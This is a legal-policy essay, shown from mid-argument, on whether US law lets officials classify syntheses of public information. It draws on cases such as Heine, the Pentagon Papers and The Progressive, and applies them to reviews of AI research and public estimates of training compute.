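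The mosaic argument is strong against former CIA officers like Snepp. Haynsworth's ruling in Marchetti's case stops the agency from suppressing unclassified material, but a reviewer could say that a former officer who picks five public papers out of five hundred has revealed which five the agency takes seriously. Even if the officer chose them for ordinary reasons, that would be hard to prove to a judge inclined to defer to the agency. The argument doesn't work against a professor who picks the same five, because that choice reveals nothing about the agency.

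The status of an identical review of public papers therefore depends on who writes it:

| Author | Could an official classify it? | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Academic with no federal money | No | None from the funding or employment |
| Federal grantee | Normally not, unless the grant gives the agency control | Terms of the grant |
| Contractor writing for an agency | Yes, if the other conditions hold | Publication clauses |
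| Agency analyst at work | Yes, if the other conditions hold | Employment rules |
| Former intelligence officer | Only if it contains government information | Duty to submit the manuscript |

### Basic research and the 1985 directive

Section 1.7(b) of the order, which protects basic scientific research from classification unless it clearly relates to national security, is narrower than it looks. Obama defined neither "basic" nor "clearly related". A paper on plasma in distant stars is probably protected, but an official could describe a survey of published methods for protecting missile electronics as applied work with an obvious military use. The survey still could not be classified if a private author wrote it, because the government control requirement would still apply.

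President Reagan gave wider protection in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of September 1985. His officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology from open sources. Blados, an Air Force official, gave one reason in his article *Controlling Unclassified Scientific and Technical Information* (1987). In the late 1970s, the Soviet collection programme had identified at least 35 conferences around the world as likely sources of data for solving military research problems. Universities feared that agencies would start vetting unclassified papers.

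The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development and production. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the agency must classify it. The agency should decide whether to classify the research before awarding the money, and it may not otherwise restrict how the work is conducted or reported unless a statute allows it.

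Reagan thus left classification available but removed the intermediate options. An official worried about a funded project must either meet the order's conditions for classifying the results or leave them unrestricted. A review article for a journal easily fits the definition of fundamental research, but a technology forecast that a consultancy sells to one client does not, because the client expects to keep it private.

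Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the directive was still policy. The 2016 Defense Department clause names it, and in 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, recommended reaffirming its principles. No later President is publicly known to have withdrawn it, but a President could replace it without Congress because it is a presidential directive. A researcher with no federal money does not need it, because the order already excludes her work.

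### The Yale report

The CIA commissioned a large synthesis of public sources on American forces. *The Yale Report* is Kent's retrospective account of the project from inside the office that ordered it. In June 1951 the office's director, William Langer, wanted to know what Soviet leaders could learn about US military power, because his analysts could hardly judge Soviet intentions without knowing what the Soviets thought they faced. William Dunham, a Yale historian, recruited 15 people from history and six other departments, including classics and chemistry. They used only unclassified printed material and finished in 99 person-weeks.

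Their 627 pages covered the organisation, location and equipment of the armed forces. They correctly identified Heavy Attack Wing 1 as the Navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic weapon, a fact the Navy had classified Secret. A physicist in the group estimated the stockpile of atomic bombs at between 600 and 2,400, most likely about 1,500. An official who knew the true number later told Kent that the estimate was too high, and that the physicist had missed two published clues. The government has since disclosed that the stockpile was 438 at the end of 1951, so even his lowest estimate was too high.

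That October, President Truman told reporters that, according to the survey, newspapers and magazines had revealed 95% of the government's secret information. Kent suspected that this was a garbled version of his remark that the report was probably about 90% correct. He also thought Truman had misunderstood where the material came from. Senior officials had formally or informally declassified practically all of it at some point, and most of it came from official and semi-official releases.

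It is less certain that the CIA then classified the report, as later retellings often say. The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Survey of Government Leaks Withheld* (1951) reported that officials were holding the survey "in a confidential status" so that Russia would not learn how many military secrets were public. Yale told reporters that all details were confidential. In both statements, "confidential" could mean the classification level or ordinary discretion. Kent wrote that his office held a large stock of copies until the CIA's director allowed one to go to each member of a committee of intelligence chiefs, but he did not mention a marking on the report. His own article was marked Secret until the CIA released it in 1994. Officials had authorised the verdict on the stockpile estimate only under that marking, because an official who calls a published guess too high reveals something about the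 true number.

The report would meet the government control requirement however it was marked, because the CIA commissioned it. Truman's order of September 1951 already limited classification to "official information". If the same scholars had written it for a university press, neither Truman's order nor Obama's would have covered it. After the press conference, the White House announced that the 1951 order did not change any citizen's right to publish anything.

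### The case of Edmund Heine

A private author can still face prosecution for giving defence information to a foreign power. The leading decision on public sources is *United States v. Heine* (1945), which Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit.

Edmund Heine, a German by birth, came to the United States in 1914 and became a citizen in 1920. He worked for Ford for most of the next fifteen years, including as manager of its Berlin business, and then for Chrysler. In May 1940 he returned from Germany, where Volkswagen had asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aircraft industries. That summer he began sending reports on aircraft through addresses in New York and Lima, and the jury could conclude that he used these addresses to escape detection.

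He took his information from magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues and journals, letters to manufacturers, talks with a few people in the industry and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. He condensed it into reports on which aircraft the factories were making and planned to make, where the factories were, how much they could produce and how many people they employed. Anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have collected the same material, and no military authority had asked the manufacturers to withhold any of it.

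The government indicted Heine with thirty-two others and tried him in late 1941. One count charged him with conspiring to act as a foreign agent without registering. The other, under the Espionage Act of 1917, charged him with conspiring to send abroad information "relating to the national defense", with intent or reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Heine appealed both convictions.

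The Act's words about helping a foreign nation applied to any foreign nation, so Hand reasoned that it would punish Heine only if it would also punish someone who sent the same reports to a friendly country in peacetime. He then asked what "relating to the national defense" could cover. In a modern war everything contributes to defence, including crop yields, medical schools and railways, so the widest reading would make it a crime to send a Frenchman a railway map. Hand considered limiting the phrase to things useful only for war, such as bombers, and to ordinary supplies already collected for the armed forces. Heine's reports would still have been covered, because they included military aircraft.

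Heine won the point because the armed forces had not tried to withhold the information. The Supreme Court had already indicated that people could lawfully pass on what the services had published. Hand saw no rational difference between published information and information "which the services have never thought it necessary to withhold at all". If people could lawfully spread it inside the United States, they could also send it abroad.

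Hand also rejected two arguments that matter for any synthesis. Heine had misled some correspondents about why he wanted the information, but Hand thought this irrelevant to whether the information itself was forbidden. He also thought it did not matter that Heine had sorted, arranged and compressed what he found, because the Act was aimed at the substance of the information, "not at the act of making it more readily available for use". The court reversed the espionage conviction.

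The court affirmed Heine's conviction for acting as an unregistered agent, for which he had already served his sentence. No direct evidence connected Volkswagen with the German government, but the company had never made aircraft and had no obvious use for American production figures, and Germany had just defeated France. Hand wrote that only "a simpleton" could fail to see for whom Heine was working. Heine did not commit espionage by compiling public facts for Germany, but he broke the law by acting as its agent without registering. The registration law still applies to foreign agents, but it does not make the facts they compile secret.

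### How far Heine's protection reaches

Hand was interpreting a statute, so Congress could change the rule, and courts outside the Second Circuit need not follow him. He also had to reconcile his reading with the Supreme Court's *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet agent, had paid Hafis Salich, a civilian investigator for Naval Intelligence, for the contents of more than fifty reports, mainly about Japanese activities on the west coast. Both men argued that the Act protected only the places and things it listed, such as ships and forts, because otherwise a jury might decide that a crop report concerned national defence.

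Justice Reed disagreed. He accepted the government's broad definition of national defence, which covered the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness", and left juries to decide whether particular information fell within it. He thought the Act was not too vague because it required intent, or reason to believe, that the information would harm the United States or help another country. He added that a person could hardly have such an intent where there is no occasion for secrecy, as with reports the military has published, and Hand relied on that remark. The two decisions do not conflict, because Gorin's reports came from secret files, but *Gorin* gives prosecutors a wide definition to start from.

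The Fourth Circuit's later cases involved people who had access to government documents. Sahag Dedeyan, a mathematician at a laboratory with military contracts, took home a classified study of how the United States would reinforce NATO, and a relative photographed it for Soviet intelligence. A jury convicted Dedeyan of failing to report this. The court upheld the conviction in 1978, accepting that the government must prove disclosure could damage the United States or help an enemy. Later courts also require proof that the government has closely held the information, which it usually could not show for public facts.

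In 2000 the same court decided *United States v. Squillacote*. Theresa Squillacote, a Pentagon lawyer, had given classified documents to an FBI agent posing as a South African official. She argued that much of their content was already public. The court held that official information remains protected until that information itself is lawfully available, and that leaks are not enough. Without an official document, a reader cannot tell which of several conflicting press estimates is right. The CIA was cautious about the stockpile estimate for much the same reason.

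Under these limits, *Heine* still protects a private synthesis of lawfully published work, because such a synthesis cannot confirm what the government believes. An author who also uses leaked documents is in a weaker position. Under section 1.1(c) of Obama's order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify anything, and under *Squillacote* it doesn't make the information public for the purposes of the Espionage Act.

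Hand also did not have to decide what happens when an author combines public facts into a conclusion that the government is keeping secret. Heine reported production figures that other people had already stated. If he had used them to deduce the date of a planned bombing raid, a prosecutor could have argued that the services were certainly trying to withhold that date. The defence's best answer is that every step came from material the services had allowed to become public, and that Hand's rule would mean little if a lawful collection became criminal once its author thought carefully about it. But a conclusion is more than a convenient arrangement of facts, so Hand's remark about arrangement does not settle the question.

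### Stopping publication in advance

The government might ask a court to forbid publication instead of waiting to prosecute. The First Amendment makes such an order, called a prior restraint, very hard to get. The main precedent is *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the 1971 case about the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The *Times* began publishing the papers on 13 June, and by the end of the month the Supreme Court had ruled for the newspapers. The justices wrote ten opinions, and a majority agreed only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint. Edgar and Schmidt (1973) analysed the decision and the related criminal laws in *The Espionage Statutes and Publication of Defense Information*.

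Two of the opinions suggest what would meet this standard. Justice Brennan would have required proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart asked whether disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Edgar and Schmidt objected that even Brennan's example involves probability, because publishing a sailing date only makes an attack more likely. Their criticism is fair, and a judge might accept a high probability of great harm instead of certainty.

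A mosaic claim would still be hard to win, because it usually depends on a foreign reader completing a chain of uncertain steps. In a FOIA case, the government may win with an affidavit that such a chain is plausible, since the judge defers to the agency and the requester is asking for the government's own record. The same affidavit should not be enough against a private author, because the government must then overcome a strong presumption in favour of publication.

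The government also lacked a statute in 1971. It argued that the President's constitutional powers were enough, and its Supreme Court brief did not cite the espionage laws. Erwin Griswold, who argued the case for the government, later said that there was "no law" authorising an injunction against publishing material just because officials had classified it. Edgar and Schmidt thought that the First Amendment leaves Congress considerable room to legislate on defence secrets. If they are right, authors have much of their present freedom because Congress has not restricted them further. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because Congress had authorised injunctions there before the government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security does not create a similar power. Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that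 the order's text rules out using it to impose a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

A publisher who defeats an injunction can still be punished later. Justice White warned the newspapers in 1971 that they might be guilty of a crime for keeping secret documents, and several other justices sympathized with his view to varying degrees. That warning concerned a leaked government study. An author who used only published papers has no secret documents to keep, so a prosecutor would have to overcome Hand's reasoning.

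### Controls short of classification

Officials can restrict unclassified information in several ways, but most apply only to the government's own material or to people who have agreed to the restriction.

In 1983 Congress let the Defense Department withhold unclassified technical data with military or space uses if exporting the data would require a licence. The Department held this law in reserve when the Quakers sued for its research bibliographies. Companies in the United States and Canada can still get such data by certifying that they will protect it. Blados explained that the law applied to data in the Department's possession or control and did not restrict fundamental research. He also claimed that abstracts in government and commercial databases, though individually unclassified, might reveal American capabilities and vulnerabilities "taken in the aggregate". His evidence was about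 the value of individual documents, including NASA papers that had saved Soviet designers years of work on their space shuttle, and he gave no example of a secret pieced together from abstracts.

The Reagan administration tried to address the concern that unclassified information could reveal secrets when combined. Reagan warned of this in September 1984 in NSDD-145, a directive on the security of computer and communications systems. In October 1986 his national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" information, which it defined broadly enough to include economic and technological data. Officials from intelligence and defence agencies also visited database companies, including Mead Data Central, which ran Lexis and Nexis, and asked about their customers and about limiting foreign access.

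The companies, librarians and members of Congress objected. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which put a civilian agency instead of the NSA in charge of standards for the government's unclassified civilian systems. Officials could ask a company to turn customers away, but they had no general power to require it. An agency could stop supplying its own reports to a database, and this control is better founded because it applies before the information leaves government hands.

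Controlled unclassified information replaced these older labels. It covers material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the programme applies directly to executive agencies and to outsiders through agreements. A university that accepts controlled data under a contract must protect it. But a scholar who has signed no agreement can write about the same subject from public sources, and an agency cannot impose the category on her by calling the subject sensitive. In its 2019 report, JASON advised against using new categories of this kind to restrict areas of fundamental research.

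An invention secrecy order can bind a private person who never agreed to secrecy. Under a 1951 law, the patent office must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, even if the government has no property interest in the invention. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent and go to prison. In 1978 the patent office imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, for an encryption device, then lifted it within weeks after protests. The power applies to what someone discloses in a patent application, and people who write reviews do not normally file one.

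Export rules cover more private work. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States, whoever developed it. But the rules exclude unclassified technology that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example in a journal, on an open website or in a library. They also exclude fundamental research intended for publication, and drafts sent to co-authors or reviewers so that the work can be published.

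Because of the exclusion, an author who is worried about a synthesis and keeps it semi-private could take on a legal duty that publishing would have avoided. If she posts it for everyone, the export rules normally don't apply. If she sells it privately to three clients, one of them abroad, and it contains controlled technical know-how, she may need a licence, because the exclusion covers her publicly available sources but not her unpublished additions.

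### Sean Gorman's map

In 2003 Sean Gorman was a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia. His dissertation used public sources to map the fibre-optic cables that connected American businesses, and analysed which links would cause the most disruption if cut. The *Washington Post* reported that July that government officials had told him the work should be classified. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, said Gorman should hand it in and get his grade, and then he and his professor should burn it. Executives from financial companies suggested he should not leave the building with his laptop.

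Gorman's map supported a much stronger mosaic claim than a list of legal fees or policy titles would. The separate sources showed where particular cables ran, while the map showed that apparently independent companies depended on the same few routes. An attacker could use that finding, and a reader could check how Gorman had reached it. If a federal agency had made the map, an official could plausibly have called the shared dependence an additional relationship under section 1.7(e).

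But a student had made the map from public sources. Unless a funding agreement put his work under an agency's control, no official could classify it, and a court order would have required proof of imminent harm, which officials could hardly have drawn from a map of weak points. Under pressure from officials, Gorman and the university still kept the detailed data off the internet and planned to publish only general findings. The pressure achieved much of what classification would have, without a written reason or a right of appeal.

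Voluntary restraint let Gorman publish his methods and the general finding that networks were vulnerable, which might persuade companies to build spare routes, while keeping the exact locations out of circulation. But it depended on his agreement and could not stop another student from collecting the same sources. Gorman finished his doctorate, published a book on network security in 2005 and founded a mapping company. Its investors included In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund that the CIA had helped to set up.

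## Nuclear secrets that need no government ownership

Obama's order does not cover conclusions that a professor without federal funding draws from public sources. But Congress has made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by statute, regardless of who worked it out.

### Restricted Data

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946, when almost everything known about nuclear weapons came from the government's wartime project, and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The term means "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Data on these subjects leave the category only when officials declassify them or move them to another one. Critics call such data "born secret" because they start out secret,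 whereas information under the executive order is unclassified until an official classifies it.

Read literally, the third subject would make the engineering of an ordinary power station secret. The Energy Department narrows it in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which lists fourteen areas that officials generally presume to be unclassified, including civilian reactors and basic science. Officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the Department's Director of Classification decides. To classify it, the Director must find that release would pose an undue risk to the common defence and security, and must weigh seven factors. One is whether the information is "so widely known or readily apparent to knowledgeable observers" that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. Another is the value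 of publication to public debate, education and economic growth. Obama's conditions for classifying information require no such weighing, so the nuclear test is more careful on this point, although the nuclear law is harsher.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that someone in the United States generated privately, without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, neither official can delegate it, and the Department must then announce it in the Federal Register, though it need not give details. An author's position before that decision is unclear, because the regulation also requires "any person" who possesses material that potentially contains Restricted Data to have it reviewed before public release. Taken literally, this applies to the professor's draft. She has no job or clearance that the Department could take away, but the Act makes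 some disclosures a crime and lets the government ask a court to forbid them.

The regulation treats association and compilation separately. An association exists when different unclassified facts "combined in a specific way" produce a classified statement. A compilation is a large number of often similar items whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to justify classification. Section 1.7(e) of Obama's order requires an additional relationship, but under the regulation completeness can be enough, so a full list could qualify even if its classification under the order would be debatable. Officials never mark the separate paragraphs of such a compilation, so a reader can't tell which parts would be safe to release. The Atomic Energy Commission's position in 1958 was that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified, but its successor's rules dropped that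 position.

Quist noted in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that there is no explicit requirement that the government control Restricted Data. He added that classifying it would generally be futile if the government could not control its spread.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made these rules lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended them. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the Department withdrew the measure on 9 July after adverse comments but left an identical proposal pending. If the rules lapsed, the Act's definition would remain, but private authors would lose the requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decide personally.

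### Howard Morland's article

In 1979 a court used the Act to stop a magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland, who said he had relied on public information. Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little formal training in science. He had no security clearance and saw no secret documents. He read reference works and unclassified articles, toured weapons plants with the Department's permission, and interviewed scientists and officials, some of whom knew how a hydrogen bomb works. He used what he learned to correct his guesses about the bomb.

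On 27 February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department a copy of the article and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The Director of Classification and an assistant secretary concluded that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data. The Department offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors declined, and on 7 March they said they would publish unless a court stopped them. The government sued the next day.

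Neither official was the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, so today's regulation might require a more senior decision. But the government could answer that it was not classifying anything new, because the information in Morland's article was already secret in its own files. The regulation does not specify whether an outsider who independently works out an existing secret has "privately generated" it, although this is the case most likely to arise.

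### Judge Warren's reasoning

The government argued that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also argued that officials could censor information from the public domain if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. On this view, the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time, even though some of them had already appeared separately.

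The defence replied that any diligent person could find the material. The magazine's account, *The United States vs. The Progressive*, quotes a sworn opinion that many competent scientists, here or abroad, might work out the design from public documents and ordinary reasoning. People with access to the secrets disagreed about how much an outsider could work out. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore for the government that the design was neither in the public literature nor, he believed, known to scientists outside the weapons programmes. According to Morland's *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, the defence's star witness was Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California.

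In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) considered appointing a panel of experts but decided it would only add opinions. He read the affidavits and found that the article contained nonpublic concepts vital to the bomb. He also gave weight to the skill of the author, Morland, who had needed to separate relevant from irrelevant information, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Learned Hand had treated sorting and condensing as irrelevant in Heine's case, but the work Warren described was closer to discovery.

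Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. He thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He pointed out that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test. That is weak evidence that the information was valuable, because a shortage of the industry and scientists he considered necessary could explain the small number just as well as ignorance of the design.

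This was still a good claim by the standards of mosaic claims, because the government identified the passages, the conclusion, the countries that lacked it and the harm they might do. The dispute was over whether those countries could already draw the conclusion, and nobody tested that for the court. Warren accepted much of the government's second argument, but he had already accepted the first. He also found that some of the concepts were unpublished, so the case is a poor precedent for censoring a pure synthesis.

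Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, which people could later repair, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. He called this a disparity of risk. In symbols, an order is justified if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × L > C,

where L is the loss from a nuclear war, C is the cost of the censorship, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of that war with and without publication. If L is a million times C, an increase in risk of slightly more than one in a million is enough. With stakes that high, nearly any alleged danger passes, so the whole case depends on the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. That difference shrinks if somebody else is about to publish the same thing.

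Warren distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and whose publication Congress had not specifically prohibited. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation, and he held that publishing in a magazine counts as disclosure. He also concluded that the direct, immediate and irreparable harm would justify an injunction even without a statute. That conclusion is the part of his decision most useful to a government trying to stop a publication on another subject, but it is doubtful because he reached it in a case where he had a statute.

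Before issuing the preliminary injunction on 26 March, Warren offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, but they did not agree to it. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested a settlement, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

### How the case ended

In the spring, a researcher working for the defence's allies found a report containing weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the injunction. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy with his own account of the design and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin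 daily, printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

The injunction lasted about six months. The appeals court heard argument but never ruled, so no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's deductions secret, or whether a judge can forbid their publication. The trial judge's order, issued before a trial, binds no other court. The First Amendment Encyclopedia counts the order among the few American decisions that have barred publication of a story.

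The lawsuit may also have helped foreign readers. Without it, they would have had no way to know whether Morland, a freelance writer, had got his article right. By suing, the government showed that he had got something important right. To prevent this kind of confirmation, the present regulation forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm its accuracy when they see it in print, but the Department can hardly ask a court to suppress an article without confirming something.

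### The Nth Country Experiment

More than a decade earlier, the government had tested what outsiders could deduce about a simpler weapon. The Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment in 1964, naming it after whichever country might next build a bomb. It recruited physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield using only unclassified information. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the project, and Robert Selden replaced Pipkorn. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing, and experienced weapons scientists told them what would have happened.

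Dobson and Selden finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. Their design was Restricted Data even though they had used only open sources. The government later released a summary with most of the evaluation redacted, so the official result is still secret. Both men have told reporters that the laboratory let them know the design would have worked.

If they are right, the experiment is strong evidence that secrecy did not keep the basic design from trained people. It is weaker evidence about what a foreign government could do. The participants had good libraries and computers and, most importantly, could rely on accurate answers about experiments that a real country would have had to carry out, perhaps badly. They produced a design on paper and did not have to make the material for it. The experiment also concerned a fission weapon, while Morland's article was about the harder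 hydrogen bomb. It tested only one team, so it can't show how often such teams would fail.

In the Nth Country experiment, unlike in Warren's case or the disputes over government records, people without the secret tried to work it out and someone who knew it checked their answer. But the team never saw a synthesis like Morland's. A second team that started with one would have shown how much time the synthesis saved, which Warren needed to know.

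### What an AI statute would have to define

Parts of the nuclear comparison are sound. A review that identifies which ways of training a model failed could save a rival a lot of money, much as Warren feared that Morland's article would help a foreign government avoid dead ends. Advanced AI also needs expensive equipment, so not every reader of a published method can reproduce the result. Outsiders can also deduce information that a developer keeps confidential, as estimates of training compute show.

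But a bomb is a particular kind of object, and "all data concerning the design of AI models" would cover a spam filter and most textbooks on statistics. Drafters would need a narrower subject, and each of the obvious ways to define one has a defect:

| Definition | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A list of techniques | Researchers use the same techniques in harmless models, and new ones appear often |
| Models trained with more than a set amount of compute | A review uses no such compute, so the law must also say which facts about those models are secret |
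| Models with dangerous capabilities | An author may not know what a method makes possible until someone builds and tests the model |

The capability test tracks the actual danger most closely but gives authors the least warning. People who write about hydrogen bombs know what their subject is, but someone who publishes a more efficient training method might learn a year later that it had contributed to a model above the capability threshold. Warren rejected the argument that the Atomic Energy Act was too vague, but his ruling gives little support to a law whose scope depends on later discoveries.

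The statute would also need a rule for what is already public. When Congress legislated in 1946, the government held most of the information and employed, directly or through contractors, most of the people who understood it. Companies and universities in many countries have developed AI methods and published many of them. A new law could exempt everything published before a certain date, but researchers abroad could keep publishing new results. The Energy Department's test of whether information is widely known would then exclude much of the field from secrecy. If Congress omitted the test, American researchers would be unable to discuss papers that their foreign colleagues could read.

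The Secretary or the deputy would also have to make each decision personally. If researchers in the United States wrote 100,000 relevant papers a year and 1% raised a serious question (both figures are invented), that would mean 1,000 decisions a year, or four every working day. Congress could let them delegate these decisions, but then private authors would lose the nuclear regulation's main protection.

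The Act's test for criminal disclosure would also fit AI research badly. Few people have a peaceful use for the design of a hydrogen bomb, so having reason to believe that publishing one would help a foreign nation is relevant to judging the author. But nearly any useful AI result will help a foreign company or hospital, so Hand's objection to punishing someone for helping any foreign nation would be much harder to avoid than it was in Warren's court.

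A statute would give the government the congressional authority it lacked against the *New York Times*, and the statute might punish publication afterwards instead of relying on a court order to prevent it. Either way, the law would restrict speech because of its subject. Courts normally uphold such laws only if they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Preventing a catastrophe is surely compelling, but a presumption that a whole research field is secret isn't narrow. A ban on publishing a defined set of instructions for a specific weapon would be easier to defend and would not affect most reviews, trend databases and capability roadmaps.

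### Andreessen's account and later proposals

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the idea of classifying AI in this way widely known. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he met officials in May 2024 and described the meetings on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast that December. He said he objected that the government could not restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, the officials answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and taken them out of the research community, and could do the same again.

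Andreessen is the only source for the remark, and he opposed the administration's AI policy and had endorsed Donald Trump. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed part of his story. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, Altman had been in meetings with officials and other companies and did not recognise the alleged plan to favour a few firms. But Altman is not an official, and his denial concerned the companies, so it leaves open what somebody may have told Andreessen about physics.

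The remark is partly true as history. The government classified research on controlled fusion and released most of it in 1958, and it still keeps much of weapons physics secret. But the Energy Department now presumes magnetic fusion technology and theoretical and experimental physics to be unclassified. Most of the physicists affected in the 1950s also worked for the government or its contractors, so the precedent is weaker for a field in which most researchers do not.

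In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) proposes regulating AI models according to risk. He would leave low-risk models largely unregulated. For intermediate models, he would require disclosure and safety evaluations, with "state-enforced secrecy" for sensitive assets such as model weights (a model's trained numerical parameters) and novel algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets, with security clearances for staff. A White House task force would set the thresholds, using criteria such as a model's capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning.

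Arnold's support is more notable because he has written at length about the harms of government secrecy. His evidence is mostly about espionage, including poor security at AI companies and Chinese attempts to steal their work. This is a good argument for protecting a company's private files but a much weaker one for classifying what a university publishes. He also does not explain how his system would treat an outsider who works out a secret method from published papers. He contrasts his plan with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to legally require developers to disclose their safety evaluations and plans. The two approaches can conflict, since a detailed safety report may describe a capability that officials would want to classify.

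Arnold also supported the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025. It would direct the National Security Agency to prepare guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft but would not make any private research secret. No bill to create an AI equivalent of Restricted Data seems to have reached Congress.

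## Which syntheses of open AI research could be classified

Congress has not made AI research secret by statute, so an official who wanted to classify a synthesis of it would have to rely on Obama's executive order. Four questions decide whether that would work:

1. Does the US government own, produce or control the synthesis?
2. Does it reveal a relationship that its separate items do not?
3. Can an official describe the damage that disclosure would do?
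4. Is the relationship already public?

A privately written synthesis falls outside the order on the first question alone. But agencies and their contractors write the same kinds of documents from the same public sources, and an official has to answer the remaining questions before classifying one. The last three columns of this table matter only for the government versions.

| Kind of synthesis | Government control | New relationship | Damage an official could describe | Already public |
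|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and data-centre databases | No, if a private institute compiles them | Size of a training run, and which site trained which model | Weak for totals, stronger for sites | Yes, once a private database includes it |
| Capability trends | No, if a private group measures them | Rate of progress | Weak | Yes |
| Surveys of training methods | No, for most academic and company authors | Which methods work together, if the author shows it | Plausible for recent breakthroughs | The methods are, the combination may not be |
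| Comparisons of cyber or biological ability | Yes for federal testers, no for private ones | Which available model is the most dangerous | Strong | In part |
| Roadmaps and forecasts | Only if an agency writes or commissions them | Expected dates and bottlenecks | Weak, unless they show official plans | Usually |

### The size of a training run

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 200,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and the company achieves a third of the peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute is

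200,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 million × 1/3 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), so the example is the size of a real training run.

Every input except the share of the peak may be public. If a company doesn't announce how many chips it has, an estimator can work out a number from a building permit or utility filing that gives the site's power supply. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 280-megawatt site can run about 200,000 chips. If the company doesn't give the length of the run, the estimator may guess it from release dates.

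An estimator unsure of these inputs might try a low and a high case. With 150,000 chips, 60 days and 25% of the peak, the total is about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. With 200,000 chips, 120 days and 45% of the peak, it is about 9.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The totals differ by a factor of almost five, but both are above 10<sup>26</sup>, which *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives as the threshold in earlier federal policy, a pending federal bill and a California bill. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>. An outsider can thus tell that a model is above a legal threshold without knowing its compute precisely.

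The result includes a total and a link between the site and the model, and both may be absent from every source. The estimator often has to assume the link, because a press release about a data centre rarely lists the models a company trained there. Either fact could count as an additional relationship under section 1.7(e), so a version an agency compiled would pass the second question.

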